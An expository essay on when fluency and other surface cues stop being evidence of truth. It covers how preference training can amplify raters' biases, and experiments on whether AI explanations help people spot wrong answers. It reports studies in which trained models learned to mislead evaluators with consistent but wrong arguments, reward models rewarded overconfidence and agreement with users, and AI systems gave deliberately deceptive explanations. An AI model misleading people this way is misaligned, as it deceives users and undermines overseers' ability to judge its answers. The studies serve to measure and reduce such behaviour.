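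Familiarity is a sign of truth only if the reader is more likely to have met any given true claim than any given false one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and that a reader is familiar with 100 of the 1,000, including 80 true ones. That reader would do better to trust the unfamiliar claims, because 91 percent of them are true. But there are usually many more possible false claims than true ones. Osorno, for example, is in only one country, so most of the possible claims about which country it is in are false. A person who hears mostly true statements about cities therefore has good reason to trust a familiar one.

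The condition fails when people repeat a claim because it is useful to them, as advertisers and people who spread rumours or propaganda do. People don't seem to correct for this on their own. The same work found the illusory truth effect with both low and high advertising exposure, though not when people had focused on accuracy. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect was about the same size whatever the proportion of true statements.

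People can learn to correct for this effect, however. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) reports three experiments. In the second, people went through a learning phase where the easy statements tended to be false, and afterwards they trusted easy statements less than hard ones. In the third, people learned this from colour contrast and then applied it to statements they had seen before. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016) reports that people learned this less easily from repetition than from colour contrast, possibly because they have had much more experience of repetition going with truth.

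The defence depends on how often true statements are repeated, so it doesn't cover every kind of ease. A font or a rhyme is almost no evidence of truth. Clear wording may be better evidence if people who understand a subject can write about it more clearly, but it isn't certain that they can. Oppenheimer cites a finding that students who used more long words in their assignments had higher test scores and exam grades. Readers in his own research took needlessly long words as a sign of lower intelligence, which would often have misled them about those students. A writer who is wrong can also write smoothly, and a machine can do so whether or not its answer is correct.

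Unkelbach's participants changed how they interpreted ease because they found out in the learning phase which statements were false. Patients who find a doctor's explanation clear, or readers who find an article persuasive, seldom learn whether it was right, so they have little chance to discover how reliable ease is as a sign of truth.

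## When does a surface feature stop being evidence of quality?

A surface feature can stop being evidence of quality when the writers change. Readers who seldom learn whether an explanation was right have no easy way to notice this.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a cue is worth. It is how often the cue appears in sound explanations divided by how often it appears in unsound ones:

*LR = P(cue | sound) / P(cue | unsound)*.

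A reader who sees a cue such as fluent, detailed prose should multiply the odds that the explanation is sound by the ratio of the cue's frequency in sound explanations to its frequency in unsound ones. Suppose the reader starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. If 80 percent of a writer's sound explanations and 20 percent of the unsound ones have the cue, the ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and belief rises to 80 percent. If the cue appears in 95 percent of another writer's sound explanations and 90 percent of the unsound ones, the ratio is about 1.06, and belief rises only to about 51 percent.

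| Sound explanations with the cue | Unsound explanations with the cue | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the cue is present | Belief if it is absent | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% | 0.36 |

Clumsy prose is still a bad sign in the second writer's work, but fewer than one in ten of that writer's explanations have it. A reader who accepts every fluent explanation wrongly accepts 90 of every 100 unsound explanations from the second writer, compared with 20 of every 100 from the first, even though the reader is no more gullible than before.

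An explanation can still be sound when the ratio is near 1. If nine in ten of the second writer's explanations are sound, a fluent one has a 90.5 percent chance of being sound, which is only half a percentage point higher than the writer's record alone would suggest.

### What fluent prose used to cost

Someone who doesn't know why ice floats can easily write one vague sentence about it. To write a coherent page, they would have to learn the subject, copy from someone who knew it, or invent details and keep them consistent. A chemist could write the page in a few minutes. Fluent detail was evidence of knowledge because it took more effort for people who didn't know the subject than for experts. If it had taken both the same effort, it would have shown only that the writer was willing to work.

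Language models reduce the effort of writing a page for everyone, and most of all for people who know the least about the subject. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in scientific papers. They used word patterns in abstracts to identify papers probably written with a language model's help, and used the Flesch score to measure how complex the writing was. They also checked which papers posted online since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

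More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

Making prose easier to write should, by itself, push the likelihood ratio towards 1, not below it. The ratio may have fallen below 1 because researchers with weak results relied on the model more heavily or left more of its wording unedited. Kusumegi and colleagues' data can't show that AI use caused the reversal. Publication is also a rough measure of quality, and they acknowledge that their detection method misses thoroughly edited text.

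Job applications show how people respond when a cue loses its value. In April 2023, the online labour market Freelancer.com gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters tailored to each job post. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed more than five million letters from around that time in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most from the tool. After its launch, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 51.8 percent. The correlation between employer contact and workers' reputation scores, which reflect their past jobs on the site, rose by 22 percent.

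Employers could not see who had used the tool, and tailoring lost value even for applicants who wrote their letters without it. The drop in value was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work, possibly because they knew the applicants better and noticed the change. GPT-4 came out a month before the tool, so the tool may not explain the whole drop. A patient reading about a drug has much less chance to adjust to such a change than an employer who receives 50 applications for a job.

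### From raters' choices to a model's habits

These cues become weaker evidence of quality when fluent text takes little effort to produce. Language models weaken them further because developers tune the models on people's judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

First, a language model writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people would like any given answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. The developers want good answers, but they are optimising for the predicted approval of people with limited time and knowledge.

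Training can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. Under the usual assumptions, if answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, people choose A with probability *1/(1 + e^(−d))*. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give the formula for the best possible result of training in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The formula implies that training multiplies the model's odds of writing A rather than B by *e^(d/β)*, where *β* is the strength of the penalty.

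Suppose A and B are equally correct but A is longer, and people choose A 62 percent of the time. That corresponds to a *d* of 0.5, so if *β* is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by *e^5*, or about 148. A model that used to write each answer equally often would then write the longer one 99 percent of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, but it still pushes the model toward any feature that raters overvalue.

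Training a model on human ratings rewards correctness as well as length if raters prefer both. However, the model can lengthen any answer, but it can give the correct answer only if it can find it. Length will therefore increase in correct and incorrect answers alike, making it less useful as evidence of quality.

### What raters reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 language models in late 2023. Each person saw up to four answers to their own question and rated them from 1 to 100. The table shows how much the rating changed when one feature increased by one standard deviation, with the other measured features, the question and the model held constant.

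| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the question | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

People also thought longer answers were more factual and informative. The density of names and numbers, which Chen and colleagues used as a rough measure of factual content, was almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed.

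Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so some of the preference for longer answers may have been sensible. The median answer had 57 words, and an extra sentence in an answer that short often adds something useful. The effect of length was also small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between a person's highest and lowest rating. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen together explained about 20 percent of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and the twelve measured features added about six percentage points.

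Length mattered even less in another set of preferences, described in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). The answers people chose averaged 956 characters, and the ones they rejected averaged 940. People also often prefer the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set entirely from cases in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30 percent longer than the one they chose and had at least as much formatting.

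A confident tone is harder to defend than length as a sign of quality, because it adds no content. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Tom Hosking and others that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are.

### Do the biases persist, and can developers remove them?

Reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, can exaggerate raters' preferences for surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that these models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons designed to test for such biases. It traced this to training data in which the features were unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected answers.

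In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available. All five gave higher scores to a wrong answer stated flatly than to the same wrong answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average. Training a language model on such scores would teach it to stop expressing doubt, even where that doubt would have warned readers of an error.

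The results for length were more mixed. An older reward model gave higher scores to wordy answers to school maths problems, but several newer ones gave them lower scores and sometimes rated a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing the corresponding patterns from a reward model's internal activity, with little loss of overall accuracy. The same method did not fix the bias toward agreeing with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model otherwise got right, the five reward models favored that answer 24 to 63 percent of the time.

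Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its score on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the fix worked. None of 30 published attempts to remove such biases reported enough evidence to rule out replacing one bias with another.

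In the same experiment, ordinary preference training without the length penalty left the model's confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged. So preference training doesn't always make a model overconfident, even when reward models tend to favour confident answers.

### A style that comes with every answer

Tuning also gives models a recognisable style. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave models the openings of human-written essays, news articles, stories and scientific abstracts to continue. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 9.2 percent of the untuned models' continuations and 98.5 percent of those by tuned versions of the same models. The continuations were similar in length, and the tuned models' text shared fewer long word sequences with a large collection of human writing.

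A style this common is weak evidence that an answer is sound. Suppose half of a tuned model's texts are sound and 98.5 percent of all its texts have the style. Even if every text without the style were unsound, the style would appear in 100 percent of sound texts and 97 percent of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. A detector does not pick up exactly the same features as a reader, and the researchers did not measure soundness, but any feature that nearly every answer has is weak evidence for the same reason.

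A missing feature can also mislead readers. Scientists often qualify a claim with words such as "might" or "in this study", and a reader may take an unqualified claim as a sign of stronger evidence. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied generics, which are claims about a whole category without words such as "some" or "many" (e.g. "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"). They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine, to rate research conclusions that were generic, hedged or in the past tense.

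Laypeople rated the generic claims as more credible, and as applying to more people, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered the same questions, gave still higher ratings. These ratings fit an earlier finding by Peters and Chin-Yee that language models often replace qualified claims with generics when they summarise research, though they are not evidence that the models believe anything. If summaries drop the qualifications from weak and strong findings alike, the absence of qualifications no longer indicates strong evidence. It was an unreliable sign even before language models, because scientists often use generics for findings from small, unrepresentative samples.

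### Does preference training make wrong answers more convincing?

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers that small language models gave before and after preference training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. 35 evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked.

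Training raised people's approval of the answers but hardly made them more correct. The table also shows the false alarm rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False alarms before training | False alarms after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
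| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the model's arguments sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Checking for contradictions, which laypeople can do without expertise, therefore became less useful.

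However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the story task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model received no story. Since the language model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could reward little except plausibility.

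Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for the version that used general preferences, and also switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they restored the missing-information problems but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They tested only this version and did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers.

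*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the re-analysis, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend withholding the story from the reward model. They did it to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Many readers do lack the time, but a reward model that never has the source is an extreme case. The critics accept that training on users' feedback has made some commercial systems mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how much ordinary training does so.

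The two sets of results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether right answers earn more reward than wrong ones. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often. Preference training can therefore preserve the value of some cues, such as a consistent argument, if raters have the time and knowledge to reject consistent arguments for wrong answers. It is least likely to do so when raters can't check the answer, which is often when laypeople most need help.

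Better training also helps readers regardless of any cue, because it makes more answers correct. Someone who accepted every answer from the corrected model would be right 72 percent of the time. If fluency in the model's prose had the likelihood ratio of 1.06 from the invented example, a fluent answer would have a 73 percent chance of being right. Experiments with users are needed to find out whether people accept too many of an AI system's wrong answers.

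## Do AI explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Researchers can test whether explanations lead people to accept too many wrong answers by showing some people an AI system's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation. An explanation that persuades people without helping them judge will lead them to accept more right answers (hits) and more wrong ones (false alarms).

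*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reported that explanations mainly persuaded people to agree with the AI. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have looked like an improvement.

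Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which the AI was only about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People working with the AI did better than either alone. But explaining the AI's recommendation did not help significantly more than showing how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right, so the losses from wrong recommendations roughly cancelled the gains from right ones.

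In a pilot study with beer reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. When the highlights also marked words that pointed to the opposite verdict, people's extra reliance on wrong recommendations was smaller, but their overall performance was slightly worse. Highlighted words are a modest kind of explanation compared with the output of a language model, which can write a fluent argument for whatever answer it gives.

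### Five ways to present an exam answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of text that language models produce alongside their answers. The participants were high school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions. Each person saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model released in January 2025. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Most participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

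One group saw only the question and R1's answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the working that the model writes out before it answers. A third group saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, similar to what commercial chatbots show. The remaining two groups read explanations that another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. Some argued only that the answer was correct, while others were two-sided and gave reasons why it might be correct and why it might not.

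| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted (hits) | Wrong answers accepted (false alarms) | All answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 |
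| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 |

The *d′* values are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates. The share of correct judgments comes from the paper's appendix because the figures there match those rates. The main text gives slightly different figures, such as 53.8 percent for the answer alone, 58.3 percent with a supporting explanation and 60.4 percent with a full trace.

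In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read a supporting explanation judged answers more accurately than people who saw the answer alone. They accepted more answers overall (66.0 percent compared with 57.3 percent), but the increase was 13.6 points for right answers and only 3.8 points for wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

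Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest when people saw no explanation, yet the researchers write that traces and supporting explanations increased it. In a footnote, they attribute the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If so, the explanations seem to have given people some information they lacked.

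They also write that only two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summary of the trace did too, by smaller amounts. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones practically unchanged.

People accepted exactly as many answers with a two-sided explanation as without one, but they were better at choosing which to accept. Full traces helped them tell right answers from wrong ones about as much, but also made them more willing to accept answers overall.

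Whether two-sided explanations or full traces are more useful depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Out of 100 answers, they would misjudge about 34 with two-sided explanations and 28 with full traces. Someone who accepted every answer would misjudge ten. People would presumably accept more answers if they knew the AI was usually right, but a format that looks best when half the answers are wrong may not be best at other error rates.

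### What 125 people can show

Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. By a rough calculation from these counts, the effect of a supporting explanation could range from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18 for false alarms, and from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 15 for overall accuracy. Even the 8.7-point rise in acceptance is just short of statistical significance. The experiment therefore can't establish whether supporting explanations improve or harm discrimination.

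Palod and colleagues' main claim depends on comparing a trace or supporting explanation with the answer alone, but they report statistical tests only for comparisons with two-sided explanations. In their statistical model, people were significantly less accurate with the answer alone than with a two-sided explanation (*p* = 0.032). They were also significantly more likely to accept a wrong answer with a supporting explanation than with a two-sided one (*p* = 0.017).

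These two results are less certain than they appear. The model's confidence intervals are narrower than those from a plain comparison of the counts, which is odd for a model that is meant to account for differences between people and between questions. The plain comparisons give *p* values of about 0.15 and 0.12, and the paper's own intervals for the unadjusted differences include zero. Two-sided explanations are promising, but their advantage needs to be tested in a larger study.

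Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments, with false trust in brackets.

| Shown with the question | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0 (29.2) | 47.4 (51.0) | 46.7 (54.3) |
| Supporting explanation | 76.9 (33.3) | 61.0 (37.3) | 51.2 (53.6) |
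| Two-sided explanation | 61.5 (28.6) | 64.0 (35.7) | 56.7 (45.9) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2 (21.4) | 51.8 (44.9) | 57.0 (48.1) |
| Full reasoning trace | 63.6 (33.3) | 61.7 (41.3) | 58.9 (43.9) |

People who thought they knew the answer did best when they saw no explanation, perhaps because they only had to compare R1's answer with their own. People who could not solve the problem are most like a patient listening to a doctor. In this group, those who saw full traces judged most accurately and had the lowest false trust, while supporting explanations helped least. These differences are tentative because dividing the participants this way makes small groups even smaller.

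Participants also said that 83.0 percent of the supporting explanations, but only 56.5 percent of the full traces, had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But a different model wrote the supporting explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached its answer. These explanations, which people found most helpful, also came with the highest rate of false alarms.

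Participants accepted 86.7 percent of answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6 percent when they called it unhelpful. They judged answers correctly less often when they called the trace helpful (55.8 percent, compared with 66.7 percent). Palod and colleagues suggest that a trace people find helpful convinces them the answer is right. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

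It isn't clear why a two-sided explanation would help. In the paper's example, R1 solved a maths problem correctly, and the reasons against its answer mostly described mistakes someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong. Such doubts apply to nearly any solution. The objections to wrong answers may have been more specific, and so more useful to readers, but Palod and colleagues did not compare them with the objections to right answers.

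### Length and expressions of doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 people read 40 questions apiece, each with a model's answer and its default explanation. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all released between 2022 and 2024.

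To measure discrimination, the researchers compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. People gave the right answer a higher probability 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, ranked such pairs correctly 75 to 78 percent of the time. Under the usual assumptions, these figures correspond to a *d′* of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models.

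People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers wanted to cover every level of model confidence, so they included many questions that were hard for the models, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right across the three sets. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot could reasonably have expected better.

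Everyone in this experiment read an explanation, so its results can't show whether explanations helped. In a second experiment, 179 people read answers with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Each type came in versions worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

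Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked 54 percent of pairs correctly with long explanations and 57 percent with the bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no difference. Length here therefore affected only how readily people accepted answers, whether right or wrong, so training that rewards longer answers can also make wrong ones more believable.

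Expressions of doubt also changed people's confidence, but they couldn't help people spot wrong answers because the researchers varied the wording regardless of how confident the model was. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely than that of people who had read the default explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

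The improvement comes from a reanalysis, so a new experiment would have to confirm it. People became better at recognising which multiple-choice answers were probably wrong, but they did not answer more questions correctly themselves. Someone who correctly doubts an answer about physics still needs to know some physics to find a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

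### Persuasive wording and false explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. They had 320 people predict whether students had passed a course or adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction from GPT-4o (accessed in March 2025). Some people got no explanation of the prediction. Others read one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive, all of fairly similar length and reading difficulty.

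The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (*p* = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase this further, so having an explanation seems to have mattered more than persuasive wording.

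GPT-4o was right about 70 percent of the time, so following it more often should have made people somewhat more accurate. If people had followed it five percentage points more often on right and wrong predictions alike, their accuracy would have risen by two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). For accuracy to stay the same, the increase in following wrong predictions had to be more than twice the increase in following right ones.

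In an exploratory analysis, people in the explanation conditions followed wrong predictions noticeably more often, which would mean they were worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones as well as more accepting of predictions. But with 40 people in each combination of condition and task, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two points. A smaller share of people beat the AI with persuasive explanations (22.5 and 23.8 percent) than with neutral ones (31.2 percent) or the prediction alone (30.0 percent), but the differences were not significant.

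An AI system can also give people a false explanation because someone has told it to. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how this affects people's judgments. In the study, 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from definitely false to definitely true. After each rating, an AI system called the statement true or false, and half of these verdicts were deliberately false. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons for it written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Both groups could then change their rating.

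People's beliefs changed more when an AI's false verdict came with an explanation. These deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, even though both were similar in length, reading level, sentiment and subjectivity. Doing well on trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem did not reliably protect people, and neither did having less trust in AI.

People seemed to believe the deceptive explanations more than the honest ones, but part of the difference may be due to what they believed beforehand. Someone who already thinks a true statement is probably true can't become much more confident when an honest explanation agrees, but can become much less confident when a deceptive one disagrees. The researchers had also selected the best of several explanations for each statement, so ordinary falsehoods from GPT-3 might have been less convincing.

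At least one trivia item seems to have the wrong label. The researchers count the statement that a plane's black box is black as true. They label as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Black boxes are bright orange, so people who believed this explanation were right. The result for news headlines does not depend on this item.

Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they did not support their conclusion. One headline was that the television network Newsmax was planning to expand, and one explanation given for it was that Newsmax supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true even if the network had no plans to expand. A reader can notice this without knowing anything about Newsmax, just as a child can notice that a circular explanation adds nothing.

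However, the researchers had deliberately included similar numbers of logically valid and invalid explanations among both the honest and the deceptive ones, so people in this experiment could not tell whether a verdict was true by checking whether the reasons supported it. That check might work better elsewhere, if reasons for false claims are more often irrelevant, but a false premise can also logically support a false conclusion.

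### When explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest benefit. The researchers gave 80 university students ten difficult LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, choosing the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. Students saw the answer alone or with one of three additions: ChatGPT-5's explanation, an expert's explanation from Bansal and colleagues' study, or the probability that the model gave each option.

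| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with a right answer | Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so the explanations did more than make students agree with the AI. Only these students scored above the 60 percent they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

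Each group had only 20 students, who together made 80 judgments of wrong answers. Students who saw the explanations corrected the error in 38 of the 80, and those who saw the answer alone did so in 22. Everyone saw the same four wrong answers, so the benefit might not extend to other errors. The paper also prints the same test statistic for error correction and for overall accuracy, so at least one of the two is probably a mistake. The difference in accuracy is large enough that this casts little doubt on it.

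Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally an explanation of it, in words or as a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 percent) after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

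In another study, 100 students were assigned to work alone or with one of four kinds of AI help. Those who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, agreed with 84.2 percent of its right answers but corrected only 16.2 percent of its wrong ones. This was the lowest correction rate among the four kinds of help, although the differences were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). The groups received answers from different AI systems, so some may have faced errors that were easier to spot.

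### Why the results differ

An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can go back to the passage to check an explanation's claim that the argument assumes something. An explanation of a wrong answer may even make the error easier to find, because it includes the step that led there. Checking the explanation of a trivia answer usually requires outside knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly lacked that knowledge and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

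In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people could not use an explanation to confirm that a prediction was right, because a student's study time and absences are not enough to tell whether the student passed. The explanation drew on facts that people could already see in the table, so it could point out which ones mattered but gave people little else to check.

Explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones on the visual puzzles, even though people could see the whole puzzle and could in principle compare the described pattern with the shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into spatial relationships takes too much effort. The explanations may also have been worse, since Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes. The LSAT and puzzle studies used different models as well as different tasks, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

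Paying for accuracy may have made people check more carefully. Palod and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues paid people for each correct judgment or answer, while Steyvers and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues paid a fixed amount. The most encouraging results for explanations came from studies that rewarded accuracy. But Cohen and colleagues also paid for correct answers to the visual puzzles, so payment alone can't be enough. None of these studies directly compared paid and unpaid judgments.

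Prior knowledge probably also matters. A reader who studied some physics at school can notice when a reasoning trace misuses a formula, while one who didn't may notice only that it looks like physics. Palod and colleagues chose people with some scientific training for this reason, so their results may not apply to someone reading about an unfamiliar illness. The students in Cohen and colleagues' studies all studied science, technology, engineering or maths, and may have been unusually good at following a logical argument.

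Explanations may also be less useful than the evidence behind an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants gave most weight to the evidence, whether or not they also saw an explanation. They did find explanations useful for identifying where the AI might be less reliable. Palod and colleagues summarise *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) as finding that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

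### Old models and rare errors

ChatGPT-5 is the newest model in the experiments that measured people's responses to right and wrong answers, and it was more than a year old by October 2026. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models but did not show them to participants. They found these explanations similar enough to GPT-4o's that they did not expect very different results.

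Newer models tend to make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Researchers had to select questions to make ChatGPT-5 wrong 40 percent of the time. People who expect that many errors may read more carefully than people who haven't seen one in weeks.

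## Do AI explanations make people overrate their own understanding?

People can overestimate how much they have learned from an AI system's answer even when they are right to accept it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot why ice floats may get a correct answer and then wrongly believe they could explain it to a friend.

People overrate how well they can explain things even without help. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* found that they also feel they understand more when they believe they have access to other people's knowledge. Anyone with a search engine or chatbot on their phone can get most explanations at any time.

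### Searching the internet

In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on whether people mistake what they can find online for what they know. In the basic design, some participants looked up answers online to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered the same questions without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as the weather. The people who had searched online gave themselves higher ratings.

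The researchers tested other possible reasons why people who searched online rated their own understanding higher. The searchers still gave themselves higher ratings when the comparison group read the same explanations without searching for them. Ratings also rose when the search engine returned nothing useful, so the information people found can't have been the whole cause. Ratings did not rise for questions about people's own lives, which the internet can't answer. Some participants might have assumed that they could use the internet when answering, so in another experiment the researchers asked participants to pick the brain scan that would look most like their own brain while they explained something. The searchers picked scans showing more activity.

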